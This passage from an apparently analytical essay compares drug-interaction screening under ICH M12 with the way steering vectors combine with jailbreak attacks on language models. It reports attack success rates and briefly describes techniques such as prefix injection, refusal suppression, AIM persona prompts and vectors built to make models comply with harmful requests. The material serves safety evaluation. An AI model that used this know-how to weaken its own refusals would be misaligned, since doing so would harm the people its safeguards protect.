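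The other models gave some harmful answers even without steering or an attack. Both rules would otherwise count this background rate *p* twice, so the addition rule becomes *a* + *b* − *p*, and the Bliss rule becomes 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)/(1 − *p*). The table applies both rules to the published rates for CoP.

| Model and vector | Vector alone | CoP alone | Addition predicts | Bliss predicts | Observed |
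|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, JSON | 11.5% | 77% | 88.5% | 79.6% | 88.8% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, compliance | 16% | 77% | 93% | 80.7% | 94.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, JSON | 20% | 71% | 89% | 76.3% | 79.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compliance | 38.5% | 71% | 107.5% | 81.8% | 81.2% |
| Gemma-7B-it, JSON | 15.5% | 71% | 83.3% | 74.7% | 90.2% |
| Gemma-7B-it, compliance | 25.5% | 71% | 93.3% | 77.7% | 93.5% |

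Five of the six results exceed the Bliss prediction, but only the JSON vector on Gemma clearly exceeds addition. The compliance vector on Llama-3-8B-Instruct looks perfectly independent. However, when Xiong and colleagues repeated the same experiment, the two together gave 93% where Bliss predicts 82%, a synergy of 11 points.

On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the other two attacks seem to show the opposite interaction. PAIR's success rate rose from 10% without steering to 14% with the JSON vector, and TAP's rose from 20% to 26%. If the vector's own rate is again 11.5%, addition predicts 21.5% for PAIR and 31.5% for TAP, while Bliss predicts 20.4% for PAIR and 29.2% for TAP. All four predictions are higher than the observed rates, which would make the vector and each attack mildly antagonistic.

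With only 50 requests per test, however, the 95% confidence intervals are wide: about 7% to 26% for PAIR's 14%, and about 16% to 40% for TAP's 26%. Each interval includes both predictions. The vector's 11.5% comes from the full set of 400 requests, and its rate on these 50 may be higher or lower. The CoP result is firmer because it uses 400 requests. If the three rates are treated as independent samples, the 9-point gap from the Bliss prediction has a margin of error of about 5 points.

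Requests also differ in difficulty. Bliss assumes that a request unlocked by the vector is no more likely than any other to be unlocked by the attack, but some requests are probably easy for both. Suppose that all 46 requests that the JSON vector unlocks are among the 308 that CoP unlocks. If their effects were separate, the two together would then unlock only 77% of requests. With no overlap, they would unlock 88.5%, or 354 requests, which is the figure that addition gives. This is the most that the two could unlock together without unlocking any request that neither unlocks alone. The observed total was 355, one more than that maximum.

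Some overlap is likely, so the Bliss prediction of 79.6% is probably too high and the real synergy with CoP is probably larger than 9 points. The same correction weakens the case for antagonism with PAIR. With complete overlap, the expected rate would be 11.5%, slightly below the observed 14%. To measure the overlap, researchers would need to compare the results for each request under all four conditions.

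Part of the synergy may come from how automated attacks work. Xiong and colleagues point out that an attack searching for a successful prompt can benefit greatly from a model that is only slightly more willing to comply. A small weakening of refusal can matter more as the attacker makes more attempts. For example, an attack with a 5% chance of success on each of ten independent attempts succeeds 40% of the time. If steering raises the chance per attempt to 8%, the attack succeeds 57% of the time.

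### Which two agents?

So far the two agents have been the vector and the attack. One could instead pair the vector with the model's safety training, which is closer to the case of ketoconazole and terfenadine. Refusal is then the object, and the vector produces no refusals by itself, so any change in refusal counts as an interaction and no additive or Bliss baseline is needed. One can test for it by comparing the steered and unsteered models on plain harmful requests. By this definition the JSON vector's 11.5% is an interaction, whereas in a study of vector and attack it is the effect of one agent.

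The two tests can rank models in opposite orders. The next table shows how many percentage points steering at strength 1.5 added to the attack success rate in Li and Kasneci's experiments, averaged over their three traits. The attacker tells the model to begin with an agreeable sentence in prefix injection, forbids apologies and words such as "cannot" in refusal suppression, and asks the model to adopt a persona in AIM. GCG and AutoDAN, like PAIR, search for effective prompts automatically.

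| Attack | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +2.0 | +5.2 | +24.4 |
| Prefix injection | +13.8 | +14.2 | +21.5 |
| Refusal suppression | +27.3 | +33.0 | +36.7 |
| AIM | +20.2 | +45.5 | +13.8 |
| GCG | +6.2 | +21.2 | +24.7 |
| AutoDAN | +19.6 | +47.7 | +29.9 |
| PAIR | +10.1 | +12.1 | +16.4 |

If the effects were additive, every figure in a column would equal the one in its top row. Qwen2.5-14B has the largest interactions with attacks, even though it looks fairly safe on plain requests, where Llama-3.1-8B is by far the worst affected. Qwen2.5-14B's increase under AutoDAN is nine times its increase on plain requests, which is synergy by either rule. On Llama-3.1-8B, the vectors added less under AIM, PAIR and prefix injection than with no attack.

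Model size may be part of the explanation. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, the average absolute change in attack success for Qwen2.5-14B was 3.3 points on plain requests and 20.6 points under prefix injection. For the 3-billion-parameter version, the changes were 3.7 and 1.4 points.

A developer needs to know the absolute risk, however the interaction is classified. AIM and the vectors are antagonistic on Llama-3.1-8B, but steering still raised AIM's success rate by almost 14 points. CoP's 77% success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat without steering would worry a developer more than how to classify the 12 points that steering added. Tang and colleagues make the same distinction for medicines, noting that a combination can be highly synergistic but too weak to treat anyone, or powerful without any synergy.

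The label "interaction" is useful for deciding what to test. Li and Kasneci's results show that, at least for these models, separate effects don't reliably predict joint ones. A developer therefore can't measure the vector on plain requests and the attacks on the unsteered model, then calculate the joint effect from those results.

### Three or more agents

The standard medical example with three agents is the "triple whammy", a name that *Frequency and Profiles of Drug Combinations Constituting the Triple Whammy in Japan* traces to Thomas in 2000. It combines a diuretic, a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID) such as ibuprofen, and an ACE inhibitor or a related blood-pressure medicine. Each can lower the pressure in the kidney's filters. Diuretics reduce blood volume, NSAIDs prevent the vessels leading into the filters from widening, and ACE inhibitors widen the vessels leading out.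 Together they can cause acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function.

Some descriptions treat this as a true three-way interaction, in which any two of the drugs are generally safe and only the full set is dangerous. To show this, a study has to compare the triple with each pair. *NSAID-Induced acute kidney injury risk in patients on renin-angiotensin system inhibitors* found that the rate of kidney injury was about twice as high in patients who took all three drugs as in those who took all but the NSAID. That is good evidence against adding an NSAID, but it doesn't establish a three-way interaction, because an NSAID might do just as much harm to patients on a diuretic alone.

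Kunitsu, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *Drug-specific risks of acute kidney injury associated with triple whammy therapy*, studied 92,880 Japanese patients who had suffered kidney injury, and compared periods on and off the drugs within the same person. Compared with taking none of the drugs, the rate of kidney injury was 9.9 times as high on a diuretic alone, 3.3 times as high on an NSAID alone, and almost unchanged on an ACE inhibitor or related drug alone. The rate on all three drugs was 1.01 times the rate on just a diuretic and an NSAID (confidence interval 0.86 to 1.19). The danger of the three-drug combination therefore seems to come mostly from the diuretic and the NSAID together.

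Comparing each patient with themselves removes stable differences between people, but not changes in their health. Doctors may prescribe a diuretic because a patient is getting worse, which could explain part of the very high figure for diuretics. Kunitsu and colleagues adjusted for hospital stays and some other treatments, and the pattern held. When they counted only each patient's first kidney injury, the rate on all three drugs was 0.41 times the rate on the pair. A protective effect that large from the third drug is hard to believe, so the figure is a reason for caution about the method.

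Testing pairs would be enough if a triple's risk always came from its pairs. Even the number of pairs grows quickly, though. Among *n* interventions there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 triples.

| Interventions | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 45 | 120 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 166,167,000 |

The last row is the number of sparse-autoencoder features that Korznikov and colleagues tested one at a time. These counts also assume a single strength for each feature. With three strengths per feature, every pair has nine versions.

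### Several steering vectors at once

Researchers who combine steering vectors have mostly studied whether each vector still has its intended effect, which corresponds to checking for a loss of efficacy in medicine. *First-Order Steering* (2026) describes results as inconsistent when several behaviours are steered together. *SYNC* (2026) attributes some of the problem to the size of the combined vector, since adding several vectors moves the activations a long way and can damage the model's general language ability. The sum of *n* vectors of equal length is √*n* times as long as one of them if they are at right angles to one another, and *n* times as long if they all point the same way. Averaging the vectors avoids large shifts but leaves each vector with 1/*n* of its original strength.

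Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, ran a more systematic test on four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They used one vector to change the language of the reply, one to shorten it and one to make the model comply with harmful requests. They applied each vector at the layer where it worked best alone. They scored each combination by the harmonic mean of its success on each goal and the relevance of the reply, which penalises improving one goal while worsening another.

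Together, the language and jailbreak vectors beat written instructions on all four models. The language and conciseness vectors together did worse than instructions on average. Combining all three beat instructions on every model, but the results varied more between languages than with either pair. Kang and colleagues suggest that vectors combine well when they are close to orthogonal (at right angles). The language and jailbreak vectors were almost exactly orthogonal, while the language and conciseness vectors overlapped slightly in later layers.

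This is encouraging for developers who want several effects at once, but it gives little information about safety. Models often refuse when a written instruction tells them to answer a harmful request, so instructions are a weak baseline for any combination that includes the jailbreak vector. More importantly, harmful compliance was one of the intended effects. A test of benign steering would combine two harmless vectors, such as language and conciseness, and measure refusal of harmful requests, but Kang and colleagues gave that pair only harmless prompts.

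That experiment is worth running because tests of each vector alone can miss a change in behaviour that appears only when the vectors are combined. Xiong and colleagues suggest thinking of refusal as a threshold, where the model refuses if its internal score for harmfulness is high enough. Suppose a request scores 1.0 above the threshold and each of two vectors lowers the score by 0.6. The model still refuses with either vector alone, but complies when both are applied, even though their effects on the score add up exactly, with no interaction.

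### The polypharmacy hypothesis

Polypharmacy is the use of many medicines at once, usually five or more. Failure-First, a research project that publishes its own reports, applies the idea to AI in its "Safety Polypharmacy Hypothesis", which proposes that every system has some number of safety measures, *N*\*, beyond which adding another does more harm than good. Each measure could be useful alone, and the harm would come from interactions between them. The hypothesis is untested, according to the report.

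The medical premise is sound but limited. Failure-First cites adverse reaction rates of roughly 4–6% per hospital admission for patients on two to four medicines, and 25–35% for those on ten or more. But patients on ten medicines are also sicker and often older, so interactions don't explain all of the difference. The number of harmful pairs also need not grow as fast as the number of possible pairs, which grows with the square of the number of medicines.

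Failure-First offers three examples of safety measures that interact badly:

- Safety training teaches models to add disclaimers, and automated graders then rate harmful replies as only partly harmful. Half of 58 replies received this verdict. This shows a possible weakness in the graders, but there was no comparison with a model that had not had safety training.
- Commercial models gave harmful answers to 24–42% of requests that demanded a strict format such as JSON, compared with under 10% normally. This is relevant to JSON steering, since it suggests that the format itself can weaken refusal. But training a model to follow formats isn't a safety measure, so the example doesn't show that safety measures conflict.
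- In a 2026 study by Fukui, instructions meant to prevent groupthink among AI agents made matters worse in 15 of 16 languages. This is the closest match to the hypothesis and the only example from outside the project. It still concerns one pair of measures, not a threshold number.

The most extreme result comes from a pilot with three models, in which safety instructions raised one model's attack success rate from 0% to 100%. Each condition had five trials. The graders were also poor. One of the small models that Failure-First uses to grade replies was 15% accurate, and another wrongly flagged 31% of harmless cases.

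Failure-First proposes a test of about 900 attack attempts, costing $54. It would add five measures one by one to an untrained version of Llama 3 and look for a point where the attack success rate starts to rise. The fourth measure is a set of instructions about output format, which again is not a safety measure. The fixed order is a more serious problem, because a rise at any step could come from the measure added there rather than from the number of measures already in place. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have to add the same measures in several orders.

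## How regulators test for enzyme-mediated interactions

Regulators could not ask for a trial of every possible pair of medicines, so under ICH M12 companies test a new drug against enzymes instead of other drugs. There are seven main enzymes, and the new drug can be either the object or the precipitant of an interaction, so a company has 14 combinations to examine, however many medicines are on the market. This works because many medicines depend on the same few enzymes.

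ICH's regulatory members endorsed M12 in May 2024. *ICH M12 Drug Interaction Studies Final Guidance* (Heymann, 2024) states that M12 replaced two FDA guidances from January 2020 in the United States. M12's recommendations are not law, and FDA's *M12 Drug Interaction Studies Questions and Answers* (2024) states that companies may take another approach if it satisfies the relevant statutes and regulations.

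EMA focuses on pharmacokinetic interactions that involve metabolising enzymes or transporters, the proteins that carry drugs across cell membranes. It covers biologics, such as therapeutic proteins, only briefly, and mainly discusses monoclonal antibodies and antibody-drug conjugates. It does not cover peptides, RNA-based drugs, food effects, changes in absorption due to stomach acidity, one drug displacing another from proteins in the blood, or any pharmacodynamic interactions.

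### Which enzymes remove the drug

A company starts by finding out which enzymes break down its drug, generally before giving the drug to patients. It incubates the drug with material from human livers, blocks one enzyme at a time and checks whether the drug breaks down more slowly. It can also expose the drug to single enzymes produced in cultured cells. The seven enzymes to test first are CYP1A2, CYP2B6, CYP2C8, CYP2C9, CYP2C19, CYP2D6 and CYP3A (CYP3A4 and the closely related CYP3A5). If none of these breaks down much of the drug, the company tests other enzymes.

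These experiments show which enzymes can break the drug down, but not how much of a dose each one breaks down in a living person. To estimate that, researchers run a mass balance study, in which they give people the drug and measure how much leaves the body unchanged and how much leaves as metabolites. EMA generally recommends having the results before phase 3, the large trials that precede approval.

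If an enzyme accounts for at least 25% of the drug's elimination, the company generally has to run a study in people. It gives the drug with a strong inhibitor of that enzyme, and usually also with a strong inducer, a drug that makes the body produce more of the enzyme. Terfenadine would have needed such a study, since CYP3A4 converts nearly all of a dose. Until the results are in, the company may have to exclude patients who take inhibitors or inducers from its trials.

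### Whether the drug changes the enzymes

The company also tests what the drug does to the enzymes. The drug can reversibly block an enzyme, permanently inactivate it, or make the body produce more of it. Each effect has its own test and cutoff.

For reversible inhibition, the company can exclude a risk if

*C*max,u / *K*i,u < 0.02

*C*max is the highest concentration of the drug in blood plasma at the highest recommended dose, once repeated doses have brought it to a steady level. *K*i, the inhibition constant, measures how much of the drug it takes to inhibit the enzyme, so a low *K*i means a potent inhibitor. The "u" stands for unbound. Much of a drug in the blood may be attached to proteins, and only the rest can act on an enzyme.

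The cutoff therefore requires the highest unbound concentration to be less than a fiftieth of *K*i,u. In the simplest model of inhibition, a concentration *I* reduces the enzyme's activity to 1/(1 + *I*/*K*i) of normal, so the loss at the cutoff is about 2%. This wide margin is partly justified because a swallowed drug travels from the gut to the liver before the rest of the blood dilutes it, so the liver's enzymes can be exposed to a higher concentration than a blood sample shows. CYP3A also works in the gut wall, where concentrations are higher still. The company estimates the concentration there by dividing the dose by 250 mL, about a glass of water, and can exclude a risk if the result is less than ten times *K*i,u.

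Some drugs inactivate an enzyme permanently, and its activity recovers only as the body makes more. This is called time-dependent inhibition, because the effect grows the longer the drug and the enzyme are together. The antidepressant paroxetine does this to CYP2D6. The company can exclude a risk if

(*k*obs + *k*deg) / *k*deg < 1.25

Here *k*deg is the rate at which the body naturally breaks down the enzyme. For CYP3A4 in the liver it is 0.00032 per minute, which means that half the enzyme is gone after 36 hours. The other term, *k*obs, is the extra loss that the drug causes:

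*k*obs = *k*inact × 5 × *C*max,u / (*K*I,u + 5 × *C*max,u)

In this formula, *k*inact is the fastest rate at which the drug can inactivate the enzyme, and *K*I,u is the unbound concentration that produces half that rate. (*K*i,u, with a lowercase i, is a different quantity.) The 5 is a safety factor. If the body keeps making the enzyme at a constant rate, a ratio of 1.25 leaves 80% of the normal amount. For CYP3A4, this means the drug inactivates about half a percent of the enzyme per hour.

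FDA's earlier guidance used a safety factor of 50 here. Yang (2024), in *ICH M12 Drug Interaction Final Guidance*, reports that recent studies and a reanalysis of older data suggested the lower factor would not cause the screen to miss more real interactions (false negatives).

Induction takes longer to appear, so laboratory staff expose liver cells from at least three donors to the drug for two or three days. They then measure the messenger RNA (the molecule that carries the instructions for making a protein) for CYP1A2, CYP2B6 and CYP3A4. The company cannot exclude induction if the amount rises with the drug's concentration and at least doubles in cells from any one donor at concentrations below 50 times *C*max,u.

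A weak response might only mean that the cells respond poorly, so the laboratory also tests a known inducer, such as the antibiotic rifampicin. FDA gives the example of a drug that raises messenger RNA 1.8-fold in cells where the known inducer raises it threefold. The drug has 40% of the inducer's effect (0.8 divided by 2), which is above the limit of 20%, so the company has to investigate further. If the known inducer had raised messenger RNA 5.1-fold, the drug would have had 19.5% of its effect and the company could have stopped.

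A company that can't exclude induction this way can estimate what it would do to another drug in a patient. The standard measure of exposure is the AUC, the area under a graph of a drug's concentration in the blood over time. The AUC ratio is the object's AUC with the precipitant divided by its AUC without it. For induction, EMA gives a simple estimate of this ratio:

*R* = 1 / [1 + *d* × *E*max × 10 × *C*max,u / (*EC*50,u + 10 × *C*max,u)]

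*E*max is the largest induction effect the drug can produce, and *EC*50,u is the unbound concentration that produces half of it. The 10 is again a safety factor, and *d* adjusts for how strongly a particular batch of cells responds. If *R* is above 0.8, the predicted loss of exposure is less than 20% and the company can rule out a risk.

Metabolites can also be precipitants. EMA recommends testing a metabolite for inhibition if its AUC is at least 25% of the original drug's and it makes up at least 10% of the drug-related material in the blood. Testing only the original drug could miss this inhibition, since the original drug might pass every test.

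If a drug fails a cutoff, the company has to go on to a more detailed model and, if that can't exclude a risk either, to a study in people. Failing the cutoff doesn't in itself show that the drug is dangerous. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary study, but a missed interaction can injure patients, so regulators set the cheap tests to raise too many alarms and rely mainly on their negative results. In *Updates on ICH Efficacy Related Guidelines* (Reynolds, 2024), FDA's lead for M12 names the likelihood of false negatives as one consideration in choosing the cutoffs, along with data on approved products and consistency between regions.

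### Why the object's other exits matter

The next step is a mechanistic static model, an equation that combines the precipitant's effects on an enzyme with the object's dependence on it. EMA's full version covers the gut and the liver, and includes reversible inhibition, time-dependent inhibition and induction. For reversible inhibition in the liver alone, it reduces to

AUC ratio = 1 / [*f*m / (1 + *I*/*K*i) + (1 − *f*m)]

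Here *f*m is the share of the object's clearance that goes through the affected enzyme, *I* is the precipitant's concentration and *K*i is its inhibition constant. The term in square brackets is the share of normal clearance that remains. Inhibition divides the enzyme's share by 1 + *I*/*K*i and leaves the share from other routes, 1 − *f*m, unchanged. For a given dose, exposure is inversely proportional to clearance, so the AUC ratio is 1 divided by the bracketed term.

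Suppose that *I*/*K*i is 9, so the enzyme keeps a tenth of its activity. If an object drug depends on the enzyme for 90% of its clearance, its clearance falls to 0.09 + 0.10 = 0.19 of normal, and exposure rises 5.3-fold. The same dose of the same inhibitor raises exposure only 1.8-fold if the object drug depends on the enzyme for half its clearance, because 0.05 + 0.50 = 0.55 of normal clearance remains.

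| Share of clearance through the enzyme (*f*m) | AUC ratio, *I*/*K*i = 9 | AUC ratio, enzyme completely blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.29 | 1.33 |
| 0.50 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 5.26 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.17 | 100 |

The last column shows the largest increase in exposure that any inhibitor of that enzyme could cause. If another route clears half the dose, exposure can at most double, but it can rise much more if the drug depends almost entirely on one enzyme. The column also helps explain the 25% trigger, because completely blocking an enzyme that clears less than that share raises exposure by less than a third.

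Some people are born without a working version of an enzyme such as CYP2D6. In these "poor metabolisers", the drug behaves much as it would in other people who take a strong inhibitor of that enzyme. EMA therefore lets companies compare poor metabolisers with other people instead of running an inhibitor study.

A second elimination pathway limits the effect of an inhibitor only if that pathway works in the patient. Suppose a drug is cleared half by CYP2D6 and half by CYP3A, and an inhibitor cuts clearance through CYP3A to a tenth. In most people, exposure rises 1.8-fold. A CYP2D6 poor metaboliser starts with half the normal clearance, all of it through CYP3A, so the inhibitor raises exposure to 20 times that of an ordinary patient not taking the inhibitor. EMA lists this combination among several "complex scenarios" that a study of one pair of drugs may not reveal, and suggests evaluating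 it directly, by modelling or in a clinical study.

If the static model gives an AUC ratio between 0.80 and 1.25 for a drug as precipitant, the company needs no further tests for that enzyme. When a drug both inhibits and induces the same enzyme, EMA recommends also calculating each effect separately, because an overestimate of one could otherwise cancel out the other and hide a real interaction.

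Physiologically based pharmacokinetic (PBPK) models are more detailed. They simulate how a drug's concentration changes over time in different parts of the body, so they can account for different doses and schedules. Before a company uses one to predict an untested combination, it should show that the model reproduces the results of studies with well-understood drugs. For example, if a model correctly predicts how a strong CYP3A inhibitor affects a new drug, the company can then use it to estimate the effect of a moderate inhibitor and may not need to run another trial.

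### Studies in people

When neither the cutoffs nor a model can exclude a risk, the company studies the interaction in people. The key tool is the index drug, a well-understood drug that serves as a standard probe of one enzyme. Index drugs can take either role:

- To find out whether a new drug inhibits CYP3A, researchers give it with midazolam, a sedative that is very sensitive to changes in that enzyme. Caffeine does the same job for CYP1A2.
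- To find out how far a new drug depends on CYP3A, they give it with a strong inhibitor, such as the antifungal itraconazole or the antibiotic clarithromycin. Ketoconazole, which made terfenadine so dangerous, is on EMA's list for laboratory work but is not among its examples for clinical studies.

Most of these studies use healthy volunteers, typically 12 to 20 according to FDA. The preferred design is a crossover, in which each person takes the object both with and without the precipitant. Researchers give the precipitant at its highest recommended dose and shortest interval, to produce the largest effect patients are likely to experience. They can reduce the dose of the object if the combination might be unsafe. Inducers need time to work, so volunteers usually take them for 7 to 14 days beforehand. Smoking, alcohol, fruit juices and herbal supplements can also affect the enzymes, so volunteers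 avoid them as far as possible. If someone drops out, EMA asks the company to consider whether the interaction was the reason.

Companies can save time with a cocktail study, in which volunteers take probe drugs for several enzymes at once, first without and then with the new drug. This works if each probe is specific to one enzyme and the probes don't interact with one another. Companies can also nest an interaction study within a larger trial and compare patients who happen to need a second medicine with those who don't. These patients resemble the drug's eventual users more closely than healthy volunteers do, but researchers have to plan the comparison in advance and carefully record when doses are given and blood samples are taken.

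An index study is designed to show the largest effect, so its result applies well beyond the pair of drugs tested. If a strong CYP3A inhibitor doesn't change the level of a new drug, the company can generally assume that no other CYP3A inhibitor will, and needs no more studies of them. If it does, other strong CYP3A inhibitors should have a similar effect. Similarly, if a drug tested as a precipitant in people doesn't inhibit the enzyme with the lowest *K*i,u, the company can usually rule out reversible inhibition of less sensitive enzymes at the same site.

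These inferences depend on a known mechanism. The EMA has not identified index drugs for transporters, because the available probes affect several transporters or enzymes at once. Companies therefore often test the medicines that patients are likely to take with the new drug, and the results are harder to extend to other combinations. Results from tests of steering vectors are similarly hard to extend, because a vector's effect on one type of harmful request is often a poor predictor of its effect on another.

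### From a measured ratio to advice for doctors

Researchers report the results as average ratios for AUC and peak concentration, each with a 90% confidence interval. A company then decides whether the change matters by using a no-effect boundary, the range within which a change in exposure is too small to require any action.

EMA prefers boundaries based on evidence of how the object drug's benefits and harms change with exposure. A doubling of exposure may be harmless for a drug with a wide safety margin and dangerous for one whose effective and toxic doses are close together. A company that lacks such evidence can use a default that requires the whole 90% confidence interval for the exposure ratio to fall between 80% and 125%. A study that found a ratio of 1.15 with an interval from 1.02 to 1.30 would fail, although the best estimate is a rise of only 15%. *ICH M12 Drug Interaction Final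 Guidance Clinical DDI Assessments* (Reynolds, 2024) describes the default as "typically overly conservative".

If the new drug is the precipitant, the company also classifies it by how much it changes the AUC of a sensitive index drug.

| Class | Inhibitor: rise in AUC | Inducer: fall in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 5-fold or more | 80% or more |
| Moderate | 2-fold to less than 5-fold | 50% to less than 80% |
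| Weak | 1.25-fold to less than 2-fold | 20% to less than 50% |

The class describes a precipitant's effect on a very sensitive object, and the effect on other objects may be much smaller. In the calculation above, the inhibitor would count as strong if researchers tested it on the drug with an *f*m of 0.9, yet it raised exposure to the drug with an *f*m of 0.5 by less than a factor of two. A doctor therefore needs to know both the precipitant's class and how much the object depends on the enzyme. The classes cover only the CYP enzymes.

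The company and the regulator then turn the result into prescribing advice, which may be to avoid the combination, replace one of the drugs, change a dose, take the drugs at different times or monitor the patient. If an interaction doubles exposure to the object drug, halving that drug's dose should bring exposure back to normal. The choice also depends on how serious the harm is, how long patients will take both drugs and what alternatives they have. Reynolds adds the practical test of whether doctors and patients can reasonably follow the instructions. Terfenadine failed this test because doctors kept prescribing it in dangerous combinations despite years of warnings.

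### Do the screens overestimate risk?

Drug companies argue that the laboratory screens raise too many false alarms. Umehara, Harrell and colleagues (2025) present the views of an industry working group in *Future Directions in Drug-Drug Interaction Evaluations*, published in the February 2026 issue of *Drug Metabolism and Pharmacokinetics*. They list overestimated risk, protein binding and the interpretation of weak effects among the main challenges of the laboratory stage.

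The industry has a financial interest here because it pays for the extra studies, but the arithmetic supports its position. Suppose that a drug exceeds the cutoff for reversible inhibition tenfold, with a *C*max,u/*K*i,u of 0.2. If the concentration at the enzyme were the same as in the blood, exposure to an object drug that depended entirely on that enzyme would rise by 20%, which is within the default boundary. The true concentration in the liver may be higher, so the screen should still flag such a drug, but many drugs that fail will turn out to be harmless. EMA acknowledges that static models with the standard concentration estimates can be overly conservative and give false positives.

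Assumptions about protein binding can inflate the estimate further. Laboratories used to have trouble measuring very small unbound fractions, so regulators told companies to assume that at least 1% of a drug was unbound. If the true figure is 0.2%, this assumption makes the estimated unbound concentration five times too high. A ratio of 0.01, which would pass, becomes 0.05, which fails. M12 now accepts lower measured values if the company can show its method is accurate and precise.

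The expert group behind M12 seems to accept the trade-off. *From Paper to Practice*, an article by Charles River, which sells these laboratory tests, reports that the group has confirmed its main aim is still to minimise false negatives, although it also wants fewer false positives. How well it has balanced the two depends on how many drugs fail the screens and then show no interaction in people.

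Umehara and colleagues also describe a problem with the index drugs. Rifampicin is a standard inducer in clinical studies, but contamination with nitrosamines, a group of chemicals that includes probable carcinogens, has led companies to look for alternatives. Carbamazepine and phenytoin, two epilepsy drugs, induce less strongly and less selectively. A company that switches to one of them may underestimate the largest possible interaction and so lose the main advantage of an index study.

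### Interactions that leave concentrations unchanged

M12's tests measure changes in concentration, so they can miss even a deadly pharmacodynamic interaction. For example, suppose a company gives volunteers a new opioid that has no effect on CYP3A together with midazolam, the index drug for CYP3A, which is a benzodiazepine. The AUC ratio would be about 1, and the company could correctly report no enzyme-mediated interaction. The volunteers would still be at risk, because opioids and benzodiazepines both slow breathing.

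Researchers can measure effects on the body in the same study, and EMA suggests this in some cases, such as when a blocked transporter may change how much of a drug reaches an organ without changing its level in the blood. But these measurements are still used to detect a pharmacokinetic interaction, and M12 has no cutoff for two drugs that act on the same bodily function.

Regulators deal with pharmacodynamic interactions case by case, using what they know about each drug's effects and what happens to patients who take both. They have a standard test for effects on heart rhythm, the QT study, and separate rules for drugs sold as a fixed combination. Much of the evidence on opioids and benzodiazepines came from patients who were already taking them, as in the North Carolina study of overdose deaths.

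In a 2016 warning, FDA told doctors to prescribe opioids and benzodiazepines together only when other treatments are inadequate, to keep doses and durations to a minimum, and to watch for heavy sedation and slowed breathing. The warning also covers other drugs that depress the central nervous system. FDA generalised from one pair of drugs to a whole group, as M12 does, but the drugs in this group share an effect instead of an enzyme.

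The agency did not prohibit the combination, because some patients need both drugs. In 2017 it added that doctors should not automatically withhold methadone or buprenorphine, opioids used to treat addiction, from patients who take benzodiazepines, because untreated addiction is usually more dangerous than the combination.

Adjusting the dose is also harder than in a pharmacokinetic interaction. When an inhibitor doubles the level of another drug, a lower dose of that drug can restore its usual level and keep the full benefit. A patient taking an opioid and a benzodiazepine may already have the usual level of each, so lowering either dose can mean less relief from pain or anxiety.

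## Whether steering and refusal share a pathway that can be screened

The drug cutoffs in M12 work because researchers know which enzymes matter and can measure a drug's effect on them in a laboratory. A similar screen for steering vectors would depend on three premises: that refusal runs through a mechanism researchers can locate in the model, that benign vectors that weaken refusal do so by disturbing that mechanism, and that developers can measure the disturbance easily, without generating and judging thousands of replies. The evidence for the first premise is good, but the other two hold for only some vectors.

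### Locating refusal inside the model

The best-known proposed mechanism is the refusal direction. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* uses the method of Arditi and colleagues to find it, taking the difference in mean activations between 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts to get a candidate direction for each layer. The paper then uses further prompts to check whether each candidate controls refusal and whether removing it barely changes the model's output on harmless prompts. Of the candidates that pass, it keeps the one whose removal leaves the fewest refusals.

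Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced the effect of adding such a vector through the thousands of connections that carry information between a model's parts. They steered three models towards or away from refusal, reset most of the connections to their unsteered values, and measured how much of the steering effect survived. Between 8% and 11% of the connections after the steering layer (900 of 8,790 in Gemma-2-2B) were enough to recover 85% of the effect. The remaining connections recovered almost none of it.

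Refusal steering therefore works through a limited part of the network, as the first premise requires. But Cheng and colleagues tested only vectors made to change refusal. A JSON vector might weaken refusal through the same connections or different ones.

### Predicting harm from the cosine

The simplest way to check whether a vector disturbs refusal is to compare it with the refusal direction. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point the same way:

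cos(*v*, *r*) = ⟨*v*, *r*⟩ / (‖*v*‖ ‖*r*‖)

Here *r* is the refusal direction and ‖*v*‖ is the length of *v*. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Once a developer has the refusal direction, computing the cosine takes a fraction of a second.

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* tests this idea on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers made nine vectors from multiple-choice questions by contrasting answers that showed a trait with answers that didn't. The traits included sycophancy, openness, hallucination and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems, and none was explicitly about refusal. They steered the models at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and gave them 100 harmful requests, plain and with two of the attacks described earlier, prefix injection and refusal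 suppression.

Steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 points on plain requests, but often by more than 30 under attack. A trait's name was an unreliable guide to the effect of steering towards it. Steering towards sycophancy generally made models easier to jailbreak, as one might expect, but steering towards coordination with other AI systems made them harder to jailbreak.

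The cosine was a much better guide. Vectors that pointed away from the refusal direction tended to raise the attack success rate (ASR), and vectors that pointed towards it tended to lower it. For each vector, the researchers calculated the average change per unit of steering strength:

slope = [ASR(1.5) − ASR(−1.5)] / 3

The researchers then fitted a straight line relating this slope to the cosine. The table shows how much of the variation between vectors the line accounts for. The last column shows how much the effect of steering shrank when they removed the refusal component from the vectors.

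| Model | Plain requests | Prefix injection | Refusal suppression | Reduction after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 66% | 2% | 88% | 11% |
| Llama-2-7B | 90% | 87% | 94% | 25% |
| Gemma-7B | 85% | 87% | 64% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 85% | 88% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61% | 91% | 98% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 84% | 88% | 91% | 19% |

Under prefix injection, the cosine accounts for 85–91% of the variation in five models but only 2% in the smallest, Qwen2.5-3B. This exception is probably weak evidence about small models, because steering changed the attack's success rate on Qwen2.5-3B by only 1.4 points on average, leaving almost nothing to predict. The relationship is also clear in the other two conditions.

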